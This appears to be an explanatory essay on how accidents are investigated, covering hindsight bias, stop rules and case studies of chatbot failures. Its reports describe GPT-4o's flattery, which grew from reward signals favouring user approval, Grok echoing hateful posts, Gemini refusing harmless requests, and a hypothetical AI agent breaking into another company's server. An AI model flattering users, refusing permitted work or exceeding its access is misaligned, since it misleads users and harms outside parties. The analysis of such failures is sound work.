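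Investigators use *normative language* when they judge people's work against a standard, which they typically define after the event. In the Asiana report, the board wrote that the crew "mismanaged" the descent and that their monitoring of airspeed was "insufficient". Praise can be normative too. The board also wrote that flight attendants "acted appropriately" in starting the evacuation.

*Mechanistic reasoning* assumes that an accident was caused by a broken part in a machine that otherwise worked. The board ruled out maintenance, engine failure, air traffic control and several other factors, which left the pilots as the broken part. Bergström argues that accidents often come from parts that work well but interact in unexpected ways, like the two chatbot changes that caused harm only when combined.

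Bergström admits to cherry-picking the 8 conclusions he shows from a total of 30. He also seems to go too far in treating phrases such as "did not initiate" as clear signs of a trap, because that would rule out most causal claims. One conclusion he criticises is that switching off both flight directors, which are guidance displays, would have corrected the accidental loss of automatic speed control. This is counterfactual, but it is useful information about how the plane's automation works. Bergström also uses a counterfactual himself when he argues that the pilots' action would not have happened if it hadn't made sense to them.

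It is also unclear how much such sentences influence readers. For a master's thesis at Lund, *Counterfactuals and their implications*, van Rooij (2024) gave participants an accident report with or without counterfactual statements. The statements had no significant effect on how harshly readers judged the operator or how far they accepted explanations based on the wider system. One null result doesn't settle the question, and it leaves open whether "if only" thinking misleads investigators.

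### Reconstructing what people knew and wanted

*Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) proposes a way for investigators to work out how the situation looked to the people involved as it unfolded. It rests on the principle of *local rationality*, which is that people do what seems reasonable given their limited knowledge, their goals and the resources they have at the time. The investigator's job is to find out why an action seemed reasonable to the person who took it.

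Dekker's main example is a passenger jet that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The official investigators attributed several of the crew's errors to hurry, citing remarks the pilots made at different points over more than half an hour. Dekker objects that each remark had its own context and that the investigators joined them into a single story. Boeing, the plane's manufacturer, listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning towards the mountains. But busy pilots can miss what an instrument shows, so the list doesn't explain why they didn't notice the turn.

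Dekker's method has five steps. For the engineer who let the agent's test continue, they might go like this:

1. Set out the events in order, in the words that people doing the work would use. "At 14:02 an alert appeared, and at 14:04 the engineer closed it" is better than "the engineer lost awareness of the risk".
2. Divide a long sequence into episodes, and explain why the account begins where it does.
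3. Find out how the situation looked in each episode. This includes what was on the engineer's screen and which other alerts were there.
4. Work out what the engineer was trying to do, knew and was paying attention to. Perhaps the same alert came up every day when software updated itself, and two more tests had to finish by evening.
5. Only then describe the events in general terms, such as "frequent false alarms made a real one hard to recognise", and link each general term to the evidence for it.

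The last step lets people compare the incident with others that look different on the surface. The links to evidence matter because an investigator who assumes every action made sense can probably invent a reason for any action. If the logs show that the engineer never opened the alert, the story about false alarms is wrong. Dekker concedes that even a good reconstruction remains tentative.

### Why a true counterfactual can leave a decision unexplained

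According to Dekker, pointing out what people could have done to prevent an accident explains nothing about what happened or why. This is compatible with the but-for test, which correctly counts letting the test continue as a cause of the intrusion. Dekker is trying to explain why the engineer let it continue. That decision had its own causes, and "it would not have happened if they had stopped the test" identifies none of them.

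The but-for test can also help with that second event, by asking whether the engineer would have stopped the test if the alert had been rare, or if stopping wouldn't have wasted a day's computing. Dekker's method supplies the facts needed to answer. He also accepts that counterfactuals can help investigators look for ways to prevent future failures.

Suppose the same alert appeared during 200 tests that month and was harmless in 199 of them. If the company tells its engineers to take alerts seriously, they will have to stop 200 tests to prevent one intrusion, and they may soon go back to ignoring the alert. The company would probably do better to stop routine updates from triggering the alert, or to remove the test machine's route to the internet.

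A 1 in 200 chance of breaking into another company's server may still be far too high. If so, letting the other 199 tests continue was also wrong, and the company should change its rule instead of blaming whoever was on duty for the one that went badly.

### When hindsight is real information

Fischhoff accepts that outcomes are evidence when events recur. Suppose a judge knows of four wars just like the one in the experiment, two of which the Gurkas won. After learning that the Gurkas won a fifth, the judge may reasonably put their chances in such a war above 50%. An AI incident can likewise reveal a weakness that nobody knew about, and the next test should take that weakness into account. But it is a mistake to assume that the engineer knew about it before the incident.

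An outcome can also be evidence about the decision itself. Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. Outsiders are often in this position with AI companies, so they are entitled to be suspicious after a serious incident. The outcome should count for less once they can see the alerts, test results and messages from the time, which show more directly what the company knew.

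Some failures are foreseeable, and "that's just hindsight" can be an excuse. To show that a failure was foreseeable, an investigator needs evidence from before it happened, such as a written warning, an earlier incident of the same kind, or an easy test that the company chose to skip. Even a written warning needs context, because a signal before an event is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings", as the historian Roberta Wohlstetter wrote of Pearl Harbor in a passage that Fischhoff quotes. An investigator should ask how many similar warnings came to nothing, including when judging the warnings that OpenAI missed in its 2026 agent intrusions.

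Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude's answers is a milder example. The harm showed up only in broader tests after release, though it may now seem obvious that so strict a limit would hurt. It is fairer to ask whether the company could reasonably have run those tests before release, and the answer would be the same if the tests had found nothing.

### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives "might help". Guilbault and colleagues also found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Dekker's method reconstructs past perspectives, so it fits Fischhoff's suggestion, but his paper explains the method without testing whether it makes investigators less biased.

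Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, argue that simple instructions may fail because people can often ignore information but don't want to. In experiments where participants knew the correct answer to a question and had to predict other people's answers, about 70% thought that using the correct answer would make their predictions more accurate. When the researchers asked participants beforehand whether they wanted to use it, only those who did went on to show hindsight bias. In a mock trial with 571 participants, the evidence included a confession that police had recorded without a warrant. Fewer participants voted guilty when the judge explained the consequences of allowing such searches than when the judge only told them to ignore the recording. Similarly, an investigation leader might do better to explain why the team needs the engineer's view from two o'clock. However,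 reviewing an incident differs from these tasks, and the reviewer may have a stake in the result.

Withholding the outcome may be more effective. The anaesthetists' study suggests how a company could do this. Reviewers would receive the record of the agent's test up to 14:04, mixed with records of tests that ended harmlessly, and would judge each decision before learning what followed. If everyone at the company has already heard about the intrusion, the reviewers would have to come from outside.

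## What decides where an investigation stops?

Reviewers who don't know how a decision turned out still have to choose how far back to look for its causes. When an AI agent broke into another company's server during a test, the engineer let the test continue because the same alert appeared every day. It appeared every day because routine software updates triggered it, perhaps because somebody had set up the monitoring in a hurry. An investigator can ask "why?" after every answer, so every investigation needs a stop rule, a stated or unstated criterion for ending the search.

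### Rasmussen's three stop rules

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1991), in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argued that the causes people identify after an accident depend on a "pragmatic stop-rule". Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, list three such rules from his earlier work. Investigators who trace an accident backwards typically stop when:

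- they lack the information to go further
- they reach a familiar, abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation
- they reach something for which a cure is available.

All three depend partly on the investigators and their circumstances. How much information they have depends on what people wrote down, and whether a cure is available depends on who is looking for one. Which causes seem familiar varies from place to place. *Stop Rules* (2026), an article by The Human Diver, a company that teaches diving safety, retells Rasmussen's example of a house fire blamed on a short circuit. People accept this explanation where wooden houses and open wiring are common. Where houses are brick, they look for a further cause, because a short circuit normally just blows a fuse.

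This makes the "root cause", the factor that investigators name as the deepest one worth correcting, partly a choice. Dekker's *Field Guide* goes further and denies that root causes exist, because accidents result from many factors. But investigators can choose only among factors that made a difference.

### One failure, five places to stop

Suppose a nature app has a chatbot that identifies plants and mushrooms from photographs. It misidentifies a user's death cap as an edible field mushroom, and the user eats it and ends up in hospital. The company's investigators work backwards and could stop at any of five points.

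| Stopping point | What the investigators find | The natural patch |
|---|---|---|
| The output | The chatbot called a death cap edible | A filter that blocks any answer calling a wild mushroom edible |
| The reward signal | Training rewarded confident answers because users rated them highly | Retraining with a reward for admitting uncertainty |
| The missing test | Nobody tested whether the chatbot admits when it can't identify something | A test that every new version must pass |
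| The overruled tester | A tester noticed that the chatbot never sounded unsure and asked for a delay, but a manager refused | A rule that testers can hold up a release |
| The launch deadline | The manager had promised a launch before the mushroom season | A rule against announcing dates before testing ends |

All five findings could be true and each could pass the but-for test, but their patches would do very different things. The company could switch on the filter the same afternoon, but the chatbot might still tell people to eat poisonous berries. Retraining might also fix its overconfidence about berries, but would take longer and could change other behaviour. The new test would catch the fault in later versions without removing it from this one. Testers who can hold up a release might catch faults that nobody has written a test for. Changing how the company sets dates could improve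 every later release, but it offers the weakest guarantee about mushrooms, because the company might release an overconfident chatbot even when it isn't rushed.

Rasmussen's rules suggest where each investigator would stop. The engineer who runs the filters can fix the output and may stop there. A researcher who has seen other overconfident models will recognise the reward signal as a familiar cause and may stop at that. If the manager overruled the tester in an unrecorded conversation, an outside investigator may get no further than the missing test. The deadline has causes too, since the manager may have promised that date because a rival was about to launch a similar app.

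The table also follows only one path. Another would begin by asking why the user trusted the chatbot, and might lead to the app's advertising. In *The problem with '5 whys'*, Card (2016) criticises a technique that hides such branches. Investigators ask "why?" five times and treat the last answer as the root cause. Toyota made the technique famous, and many hospitals now use it.

In Card's example, a patient receives another patient's medicine. One chain of causes is that nobody checked the patient's wristband because it was missing, it was missing because the ward's printer had broken, and the printer had broken because its bad design let a label jam. An equally reasonable chain starts with two patients with similar names in one room, continues through a nursing shortage and a norovirus outbreak, and ends at a culture of "just get the job done". A fuller diagram of the same incident shows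 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. Many of these may not be worth correcting, so a team that names only one loses less than the count suggests. But the first chain leads to a new printer and the second to a new workplace culture, and the technique doesn't help a team choose between them.

### Why investigators find the causes they look for

Many investigators work from a manual. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals for their accident models, meaning their assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, which allow for many factors but still connect them through sequences of cause and effect. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers concluded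 that the causes investigators find reflect the accident model they start with, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix. If the mushroom company's incident form has boxes for "model", "data" and "prompt", its staff will probably name a cause that fits one of them and leave out the overruled tester, who fits none.

Where an investigation stops may depend less on the manual than on the person using it. Cedergren and Petersen analysed all 35 reports on railway accidents, excluding trams and subways, that three Scandinavian investigation boards issued in 2008 and 2009. They classified every sentence describing a cause in the reports' analysis sections. Depending on the board, 68 to 78% of the causes concerned equipment, physical processes or the actions of staff, 19 to 27% concerned the company and its management, and only 3 to 5% concerned regulators, government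 or relations between organisations. The proportions were similar even though two of the boards consistently used a formal method and the third used no specific one.

Cedergren and Petersen suggest that the pattern arose because investigators focused on what they knew best. Most had worked in technical or operational jobs, such as driving trains. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on interviews with two people from each board. The percentages also don't prove that the boards neglected regulators, because nobody knows what the right proportions would be.

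More time and money don't necessarily lead investigators further back along the chain of causes. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compares three inquiries into the death of a heart patient at a Swedish university hospital in 2010. Her intensive care unit was short of beds, so doctors moved her to another one, where a nurse found her lifeless that night. The hospital investigated for 4 months and wrote 14 pages. The health regulator took 24 months and wrote 18 pages, mainly reviewing the hospital's work. The national accident investigation authority took 33 months and wrote 81 pages.

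The hospital and the accident authority each named four causes. All eight fell within the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death, and none concerned the wider health system. The authority also noted 17 incident reports about heart monitoring in the same unit between 2006 and 2012, and that the monitor's manual was 366 pages long. But according to Wrigstad and colleagues, none of the three inquiries discussed how the staff and the equipment worked together.

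Agreement among the inquiries is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later ones could draw on the hospital's report. Wrigstad and colleagues also began with their own view of what a good investigation covers, so they too may have found what they looked for. By law, the accident authority could address its recommendations only to regulators, yet it named no cause at that level, which complicates the idea that investigators stop where they can recommend a cure.

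### When the available fix decides the cause

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators about how they work in practice. The investigators' fields included railways, shipping, nuclear power and patient safety, according to The Human Diver. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which somebody could devise a practical remedy. In those cases the available remedies partly determined which causes the investigators found, although in principle they find the causes first and then choose remedies.

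Ben Hutchinson's summary of the study lists some cruder stop rules. Some investigators stopped once they had described factors three steps back from the event, or once they had about five fixes. They also described running short of time and money, struggling to interview people outside their own company, and facing managers who disliked criticism. Some investigations ended by recommending changes that the organisation was already considering. The investigators still believed they followed the ideal, and none named poor methods as a constraint. Interviews with 22 people can show that such pressures exist but not how often they decide the result. An air traffic study described in the magazine *HindSight* found similar pressures in Sweden, including the discomfort that some recommendations would cause for the organisation or for relationships within it.

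Hospitals, like AI companies, often investigate their own failures. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) reviews these investigations. Local teams usually conduct them, not specialist accident investigators, and have 60 days in the UK or 45 in the United States. The teams may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", leaving out causes that the hospital considers beyond its remit or means. They also tend to recommend reminders and other weak measures instead of redesigning equipment or procedures. The paper cites estimates that hospitals carry out only 45 to 70% of the recommended actions.

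In one case from the review, a patient received the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The surgeon had brought the correct lens to the operating room, but an assistant had brought the wrong one. The investigators blamed the presence of more than one lens and a failure to double-check. The hospital responded with a training programme, better documentation, a poster about double-checking and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens. A year later another patient at the hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

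One recurrence can't show that a longer investigation would have prevented the second mistake. The investigators had already found a useful cause, the extra lens, but none of the measures that Peerally and colleagues list would have kept it out of the room.

### The case for stopping early

Investigators have to stop somewhere, and a cause close to the event is often the best one to correct. Card makes this point despite criticising the five whys. If a hospital could have one perfect safeguard, it should be one that makes it impossible to give medicine without checking the wristband. The printer's design would then no longer matter for this error. A perfect mushroom filter would likewise have protected the user whatever the launch date. Perfect safeguards are rare, and a change of culture could prevent many other kinds of error. But even an imperfect safeguard near the event may prevent more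 repeats of the error than a better printer would.

A distant cause can also be a poor place to intervene. Card corrects a story that teachers of the five whys like to tell, in which the Washington Monument is decaying because cleaners use harsh chemicals to remove pigeon droppings. The pigeons come for spiders, the spiders come for midges, and the midges come for the lights, so the solution is to switch the lights on an hour later. According to Card, the building was the Lincoln Memorial, and the damage came from water used to wash off midges that had flown into the walls. Switching the lights on later reduced the midges by about 85%, but tourists who had travelled hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day, and the lights went back to their old schedule.

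In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023) defends the search for correctable causes more broadly. He is defending the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) describes the model as one of the most popular in safety science, and also widely criticised. Each slice of cheese is a defence against accidents, its holes are weaknesses, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from unsafe acts by staff, and others from conditions that managers may have created years earlier.

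The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects that Reason merely reinvented an older picture of accidents as a row of falling dominoes, with one root cause at the start. Hopkins replies that the first domino's fall is enough to bring down the rest, whereas in Reason's model the failure of one defence doesn't make the next one fail. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient on its own. Hopkins is right about this, and Reason's model allows for several causes, including organisational ones.

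Dekker questions the value of looking back for causes, on the grounds that the past doesn't entirely determine the future. Hopkins answers that investigators need to know only what would have prevented the accident, so that they can make similar accidents less likely, and that this doesn't require predicting the future. This is also a good answer, although Hopkins goes too far when he adds that hindsight is a virtue rather than a vice in an investigation meant for prevention. Fischhoff's students had nobody to blame for the war they read about, but learning its outcome still changed which facts they considered relevant.

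Any accident has infinitely many but-for causes, and some are not worth investigating. An injured worker would not have been hurt if they had stayed at home, for example, but nobody learns much from that. Hopkins therefore recommends that investigators concentrate on causes that someone has the capacity to control.

### What survives of the critique

Hopkins's rule excludes the worker's decision to go to work, but it excludes none of the five stopping points in the mushroom case. An engineer controls the filter, a manager controls the deadline, and a regulator might be able to require a test. If investigators take "someone" in the rule to mean someone in their own department, they will stop at a cause of mutual convenience.

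The difficulty grows when several organisations are involved. Peerally and colleagues describe hospitals that take responsibility for hazards created by equipment suppliers they have no power to change. Suppose the nature app's company rents its model from a larger developer. The company can't change the reward signal, so its investigators may stop at their own filter. Other companies that rent the same model then won't learn that it is overconfident.

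Another remaining objection is that accidents can happen when nothing looks broken. About three quarters of the causes in the Scandinavian railway reports were deviations or deficiencies, such as a malfunction or a driver's failure to follow a rule. An investigator looking for these could miss two chatbot changes that are harmless separately and cause failures only together. Neither change looks abnormal, so neither fits Rasmussen's description of a familiar, abnormal event. Reason's model can cover this case if the lack of a test for the combination counts as a hole, but the investigator has to think of that test first.

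These objections don't require every investigation to continue up to the government, but an investigation shouldn't end just because a fix has stopped the harm. The app company could switch on its filter on the day of the poisoning and spend the next month finding out why the manager overruled the tester.

### Likely stop rules in an AI company

The EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents put documented time pressure on AI companies, but an investigation can continue after the initial report, which only has to give the likely cause. AI companies seem likely to follow other stop rules too, but the ones below are inferred from hospitals, railways and other industries, not documented at AI companies.

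A company may stop investigating once it has a patch that works. Engineers who have rolled back an update and seen the failure disappear have other work to do, and they may give whatever they changed as the explanation. This doesn't always happen. OpenAI kept looking for the cause of GPT-4o's flattery after its rollback. Anthropic blamed a line in the system prompt for part of the decline in Claude Code, but it also promised broader tests, so its investigation extended to a gap in its testing.

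Legal exposure could make a company's public account stop earlier than its internal one. In the mushroom case, the tester's warning would help the poisoned user's lawyers show that the company knew about the problem. A missing test looks more like an oversight, so the company's lawyers may prefer an explanation that ends with the missing test. Trade secrets could also keep the reward signal out of the public account. The details of how a company trains its models are commercially valuable, so it might publish only that "a change in training" caused the failure. Other developers then couldn't check whether they had made the same change.

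The release of a new model can also end an investigation, because the company may see little reason to spend staff time and computing power on the faulty model it replaced. If the company trained both models with the same reward signal, the new one could have the same fault. If AI investigators resemble the railway investigators, those who build models for a living will find more causes in training data and prompts than in management decisions.

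The Human Diver suggests that investigators state where they stopped and why. The app company could write that it traced the error to a reward signal and a missing test, withheld details of the reward for commercial reasons, and did not examine the decision to launch. Readers would then know that the launch decision might also have been a cause.

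## How well have explanations of chatbot failures held up?

Google's explanation of a failure in February 2024 shows how little a company could once publish. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers and America's founders as people of various races and refused some harmless requests. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that engineers had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become more cautious than intended. He gave no measurements. Google restored images of people about six months later with a newer image model, so outsiders couldn't tell whether correcting the tuning would have been enough.

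Companies have since published more detail, and enough time has passed to compare some of their explanations with later events.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people absurdly and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

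OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. The post gave a single cause, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but offered no evidence for this. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin".

In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said it had wanted the update to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. It had also added a reward signal based on the thumbs ratings. The company now believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Memory seemed to make the flattery worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

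Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the technical name for such flattery, so those results couldn't show which change made it worse. After the failure, the company didn't report training another version that left out the thumbs signal or any of the other changes. It fairly called its explanation an "early assessment".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating the update found one cause: OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. That is close to the first account. The explanations are compatible if removing the thumbs signal would have been enough to prevent the harm, as in the earlier example of two changes that cause failures only together. A 2023 Anthropic study, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, gives independent reason to suspect that signal. In the study, models trained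 to predict human preferences often rated well-written flattery above more accurate answers. This supports the claim that training on approval encourages flattery, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed to this update.

The same preference for flattery undermined OpenAI's checks. Before launch, the company gave the new version to a small number of users, who liked it. Four employees told the Times that these users were also more likely to come back every day. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it by asking whether users approved, so a model that had learned to flatter would tend to pass.

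The accounts differ more over what OpenAI's own testers noticed. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company launched anyway because its other results were good, and later said this was "the wrong call". But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. That discussion may never have reached the formal test results, but the employees' account suggests that some testers had correctly identified the problem, rather than having only the vague unease that OpenAI described.

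OpenAI also said little in either account about the version it restored, which dated from late March. The company described that version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The April changes may explain why the flattery got worse that month, but not why the March version was already too flattering.

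Later models did improve. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the *GPT-5 System Card* listed less sycophancy among the advances. On a fixed set of test conversations where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, according to passages quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so its improvement doesn't confirm what went wrong in April. The result also depends on what a test counts as sycophancy. GPT-5 still did poorly on ELEPHANT, which measures how readily models validate people who ask for advice about their lives.

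OpenAI kept at least part of its promise to test for these problems. After users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, the company made it warmer and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its user forum. OpenAI admitted in May that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process, and in October its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance.

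The commercial pressure to please users remained. That same October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had not addressed in either of its accounts whether goals like this influenced its choice of reward signals or its decision to overrule the testers.

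### Grok in May 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about the New York Knicks basketball team, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*.

xAI attributed Grok's comments about South African race relations to "an unauthorized modification" of its system prompt at about 3:15 a.m., according to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the usual review. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt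 changes after racist responses* (2025).

A changed prompt is a believable cause, since the behaviour began suddenly and kept returning to one topic. Grok seemed normal again by the next day, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. But xAI didn't say who wrote the added text or publish it, so nobody outside the company could test whether it produced the same replies. The Decoder noted that xAI also had not clarified whether the same change was the reason Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

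Grok itself told users that a "rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts. This added no evidence, because a chatbot can repeat what people are already posting about an incident, or invent a plausible story, without any record of what its developer changed.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A group of US lawmakers wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

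Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This didn't explain all the posts, because some of the Nazi references came without any such prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A few days later xAI gave a fuller account, saying that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The company said it had identified three responsible passages through "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning that it removed parts of the instructions to see what changed. One passage told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo hateful posts instead of refusing.

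This explanation was better than the one in May. xAI quoted the suspect lines and described a suitable kind of experiment, but it published no results. Readers therefore don't know how often Grok produced hateful replies with all three lines, with each line removed, or with none of them. Without those results, they can't tell whether one line was enough to cause the replies or whether it took all three together.

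Another possible cause was a line that xAI added to Grok's public prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* The line resembles one of the three that xAI blamed but wasn't among them. According to The Decoder, xAI reversed its prompt changes after the racist replies. The company also switched off Grok's replies for a time, removed the old instructions and reorganised the code. Because xAI made several changes, we can't tell which one mattered from the fact that the hateful posts stopped.

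Musk blamed the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes him complaining that the internet contains a "vast mountain" of left-wing writing, a much smaller one of right-wing writing, and little in between. Musk and xAI could both be partly right. The restored instructions could explain why Grok behaved differently on 8 July than on 6 July, but they don't explain why a model with permission to offend people would go as far as praising Hitler. Its training may explain that.

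xAI had promised three safeguards in May, less than two months earlier. None prevented the July failure.

| Promised in May | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts so that the public can review them | The line about political incorrectness was public, but the old instructions entered through other code |
| Stop employees from changing the prompt without review | xAI blamed a code update and didn't describe it as unauthorised |
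| Have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock | The faulty update ran for 16 hours |

xAI designed the review rule to address the cause it had named in May, an employee acting without permission. But an authorised change can be just as harmful, and checking who approved a prompt doesn't show how the model will respond to it. Testing Grok's replies after every change to its instructions might have caught both failures. Monitoring should also have helped in July, whatever the cause. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, yet the update stayed live until about 3 p.m.

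The July incident soon contributed to another one. According to an xAI statement that Willison quotes, when users asked Grok 4, a newer model, for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Removing the old instructions from xAI's code could not have removed that meme from the web. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 also sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI changed the prompts to address both problems.

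In a different kind of failure at the start of 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of children at users' request. Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026) reported that Grok itself had posted an explanation, which blamed "lapses in safeguards" and promised improvements. xAI had not issued a formal statement at that point, according to PPC Land's *Grok safety failure*. "Lapses in safeguards" barely counts as an explanation, because it would be true of almost any harmful image that a filter failed to block. Readers also can't always tell whether Grok or xAI's staff wrote a post. The July apology appeared on Grok's account too, but Maginative judged that xAI's staff had written it.

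### Anthropic's three bugs

In August 2025 some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the decline to faults in the systems that run the models, not in the models themselves:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
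- On 25 August, engineers misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- In late August, new code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. A shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones.

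These faults are much easier to investigate than a chatbot's tendency to flatter users. Each began with a particular change and affected particular servers or models, and the right behaviour, such as which type of server should handle a request, was not a matter of taste. For the compiler bug, engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the wrong result but gave the right one on a different kind of chip. This shows that the bug exists, whether or not users' complaints are accurate.

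An earlier patch had also masked the compiler bug for eight months. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to correct what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. Removing it exposed the deeper compiler bug, which they hadn't known it was masking.

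The investigation still had gaps. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code for that model as a precaution. It also attributed the reported problems to "infrastructure bugs alone", which is harder to establish than that the bugs existed, because finding three faults doesn't rule out a fourth. According to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models on 12 September, ten minutes before announcing that it had identified the root causes.

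Anthropic's description of the scale changed too. In an early notice that Willison quotes, it said the Sonnet 4 bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests. The full post-mortem added that about 30% of people using Claude Code during the period had at least one request go to the wrong type of server. Both can be true, since someone who sends many requests is more likely to encounter a rare fault, but a user who read only the first would have underestimated the problem.

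Anthropic also gave three reasons why it had taken weeks to find the bugs. Its tests missed the decline because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, according to passages that Willison reproduces. Claude also ran on three kinds of hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside programmers emphasised this difficulty too.

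### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems its customers use. Seven months later, it published the post-mortem on Claude Code's forgetful sessions and overly strict word limit, both discussed earlier as examples of patches. Users had again noticed a decline that the company's tests did not at first reproduce.

A third cause in the 2026 explanation was that on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long delays had made the program seem frozen. The company knew from its own tests that results would be slightly worse, but it misjudged how much users would mind. It reversed the change on 7 April. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, and together they looked like one vague, inconsistent decline. An investigator searching for a single cause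 would have struggled to find one that fit the dates.

The evidence that the word limit did harm was a 3 per cent drop in one test score. One score in a large set of tests could fall by chance, but that is less likely here because the same drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic also said that the limit had hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", but did not identify those changes or report the effect of each combination.

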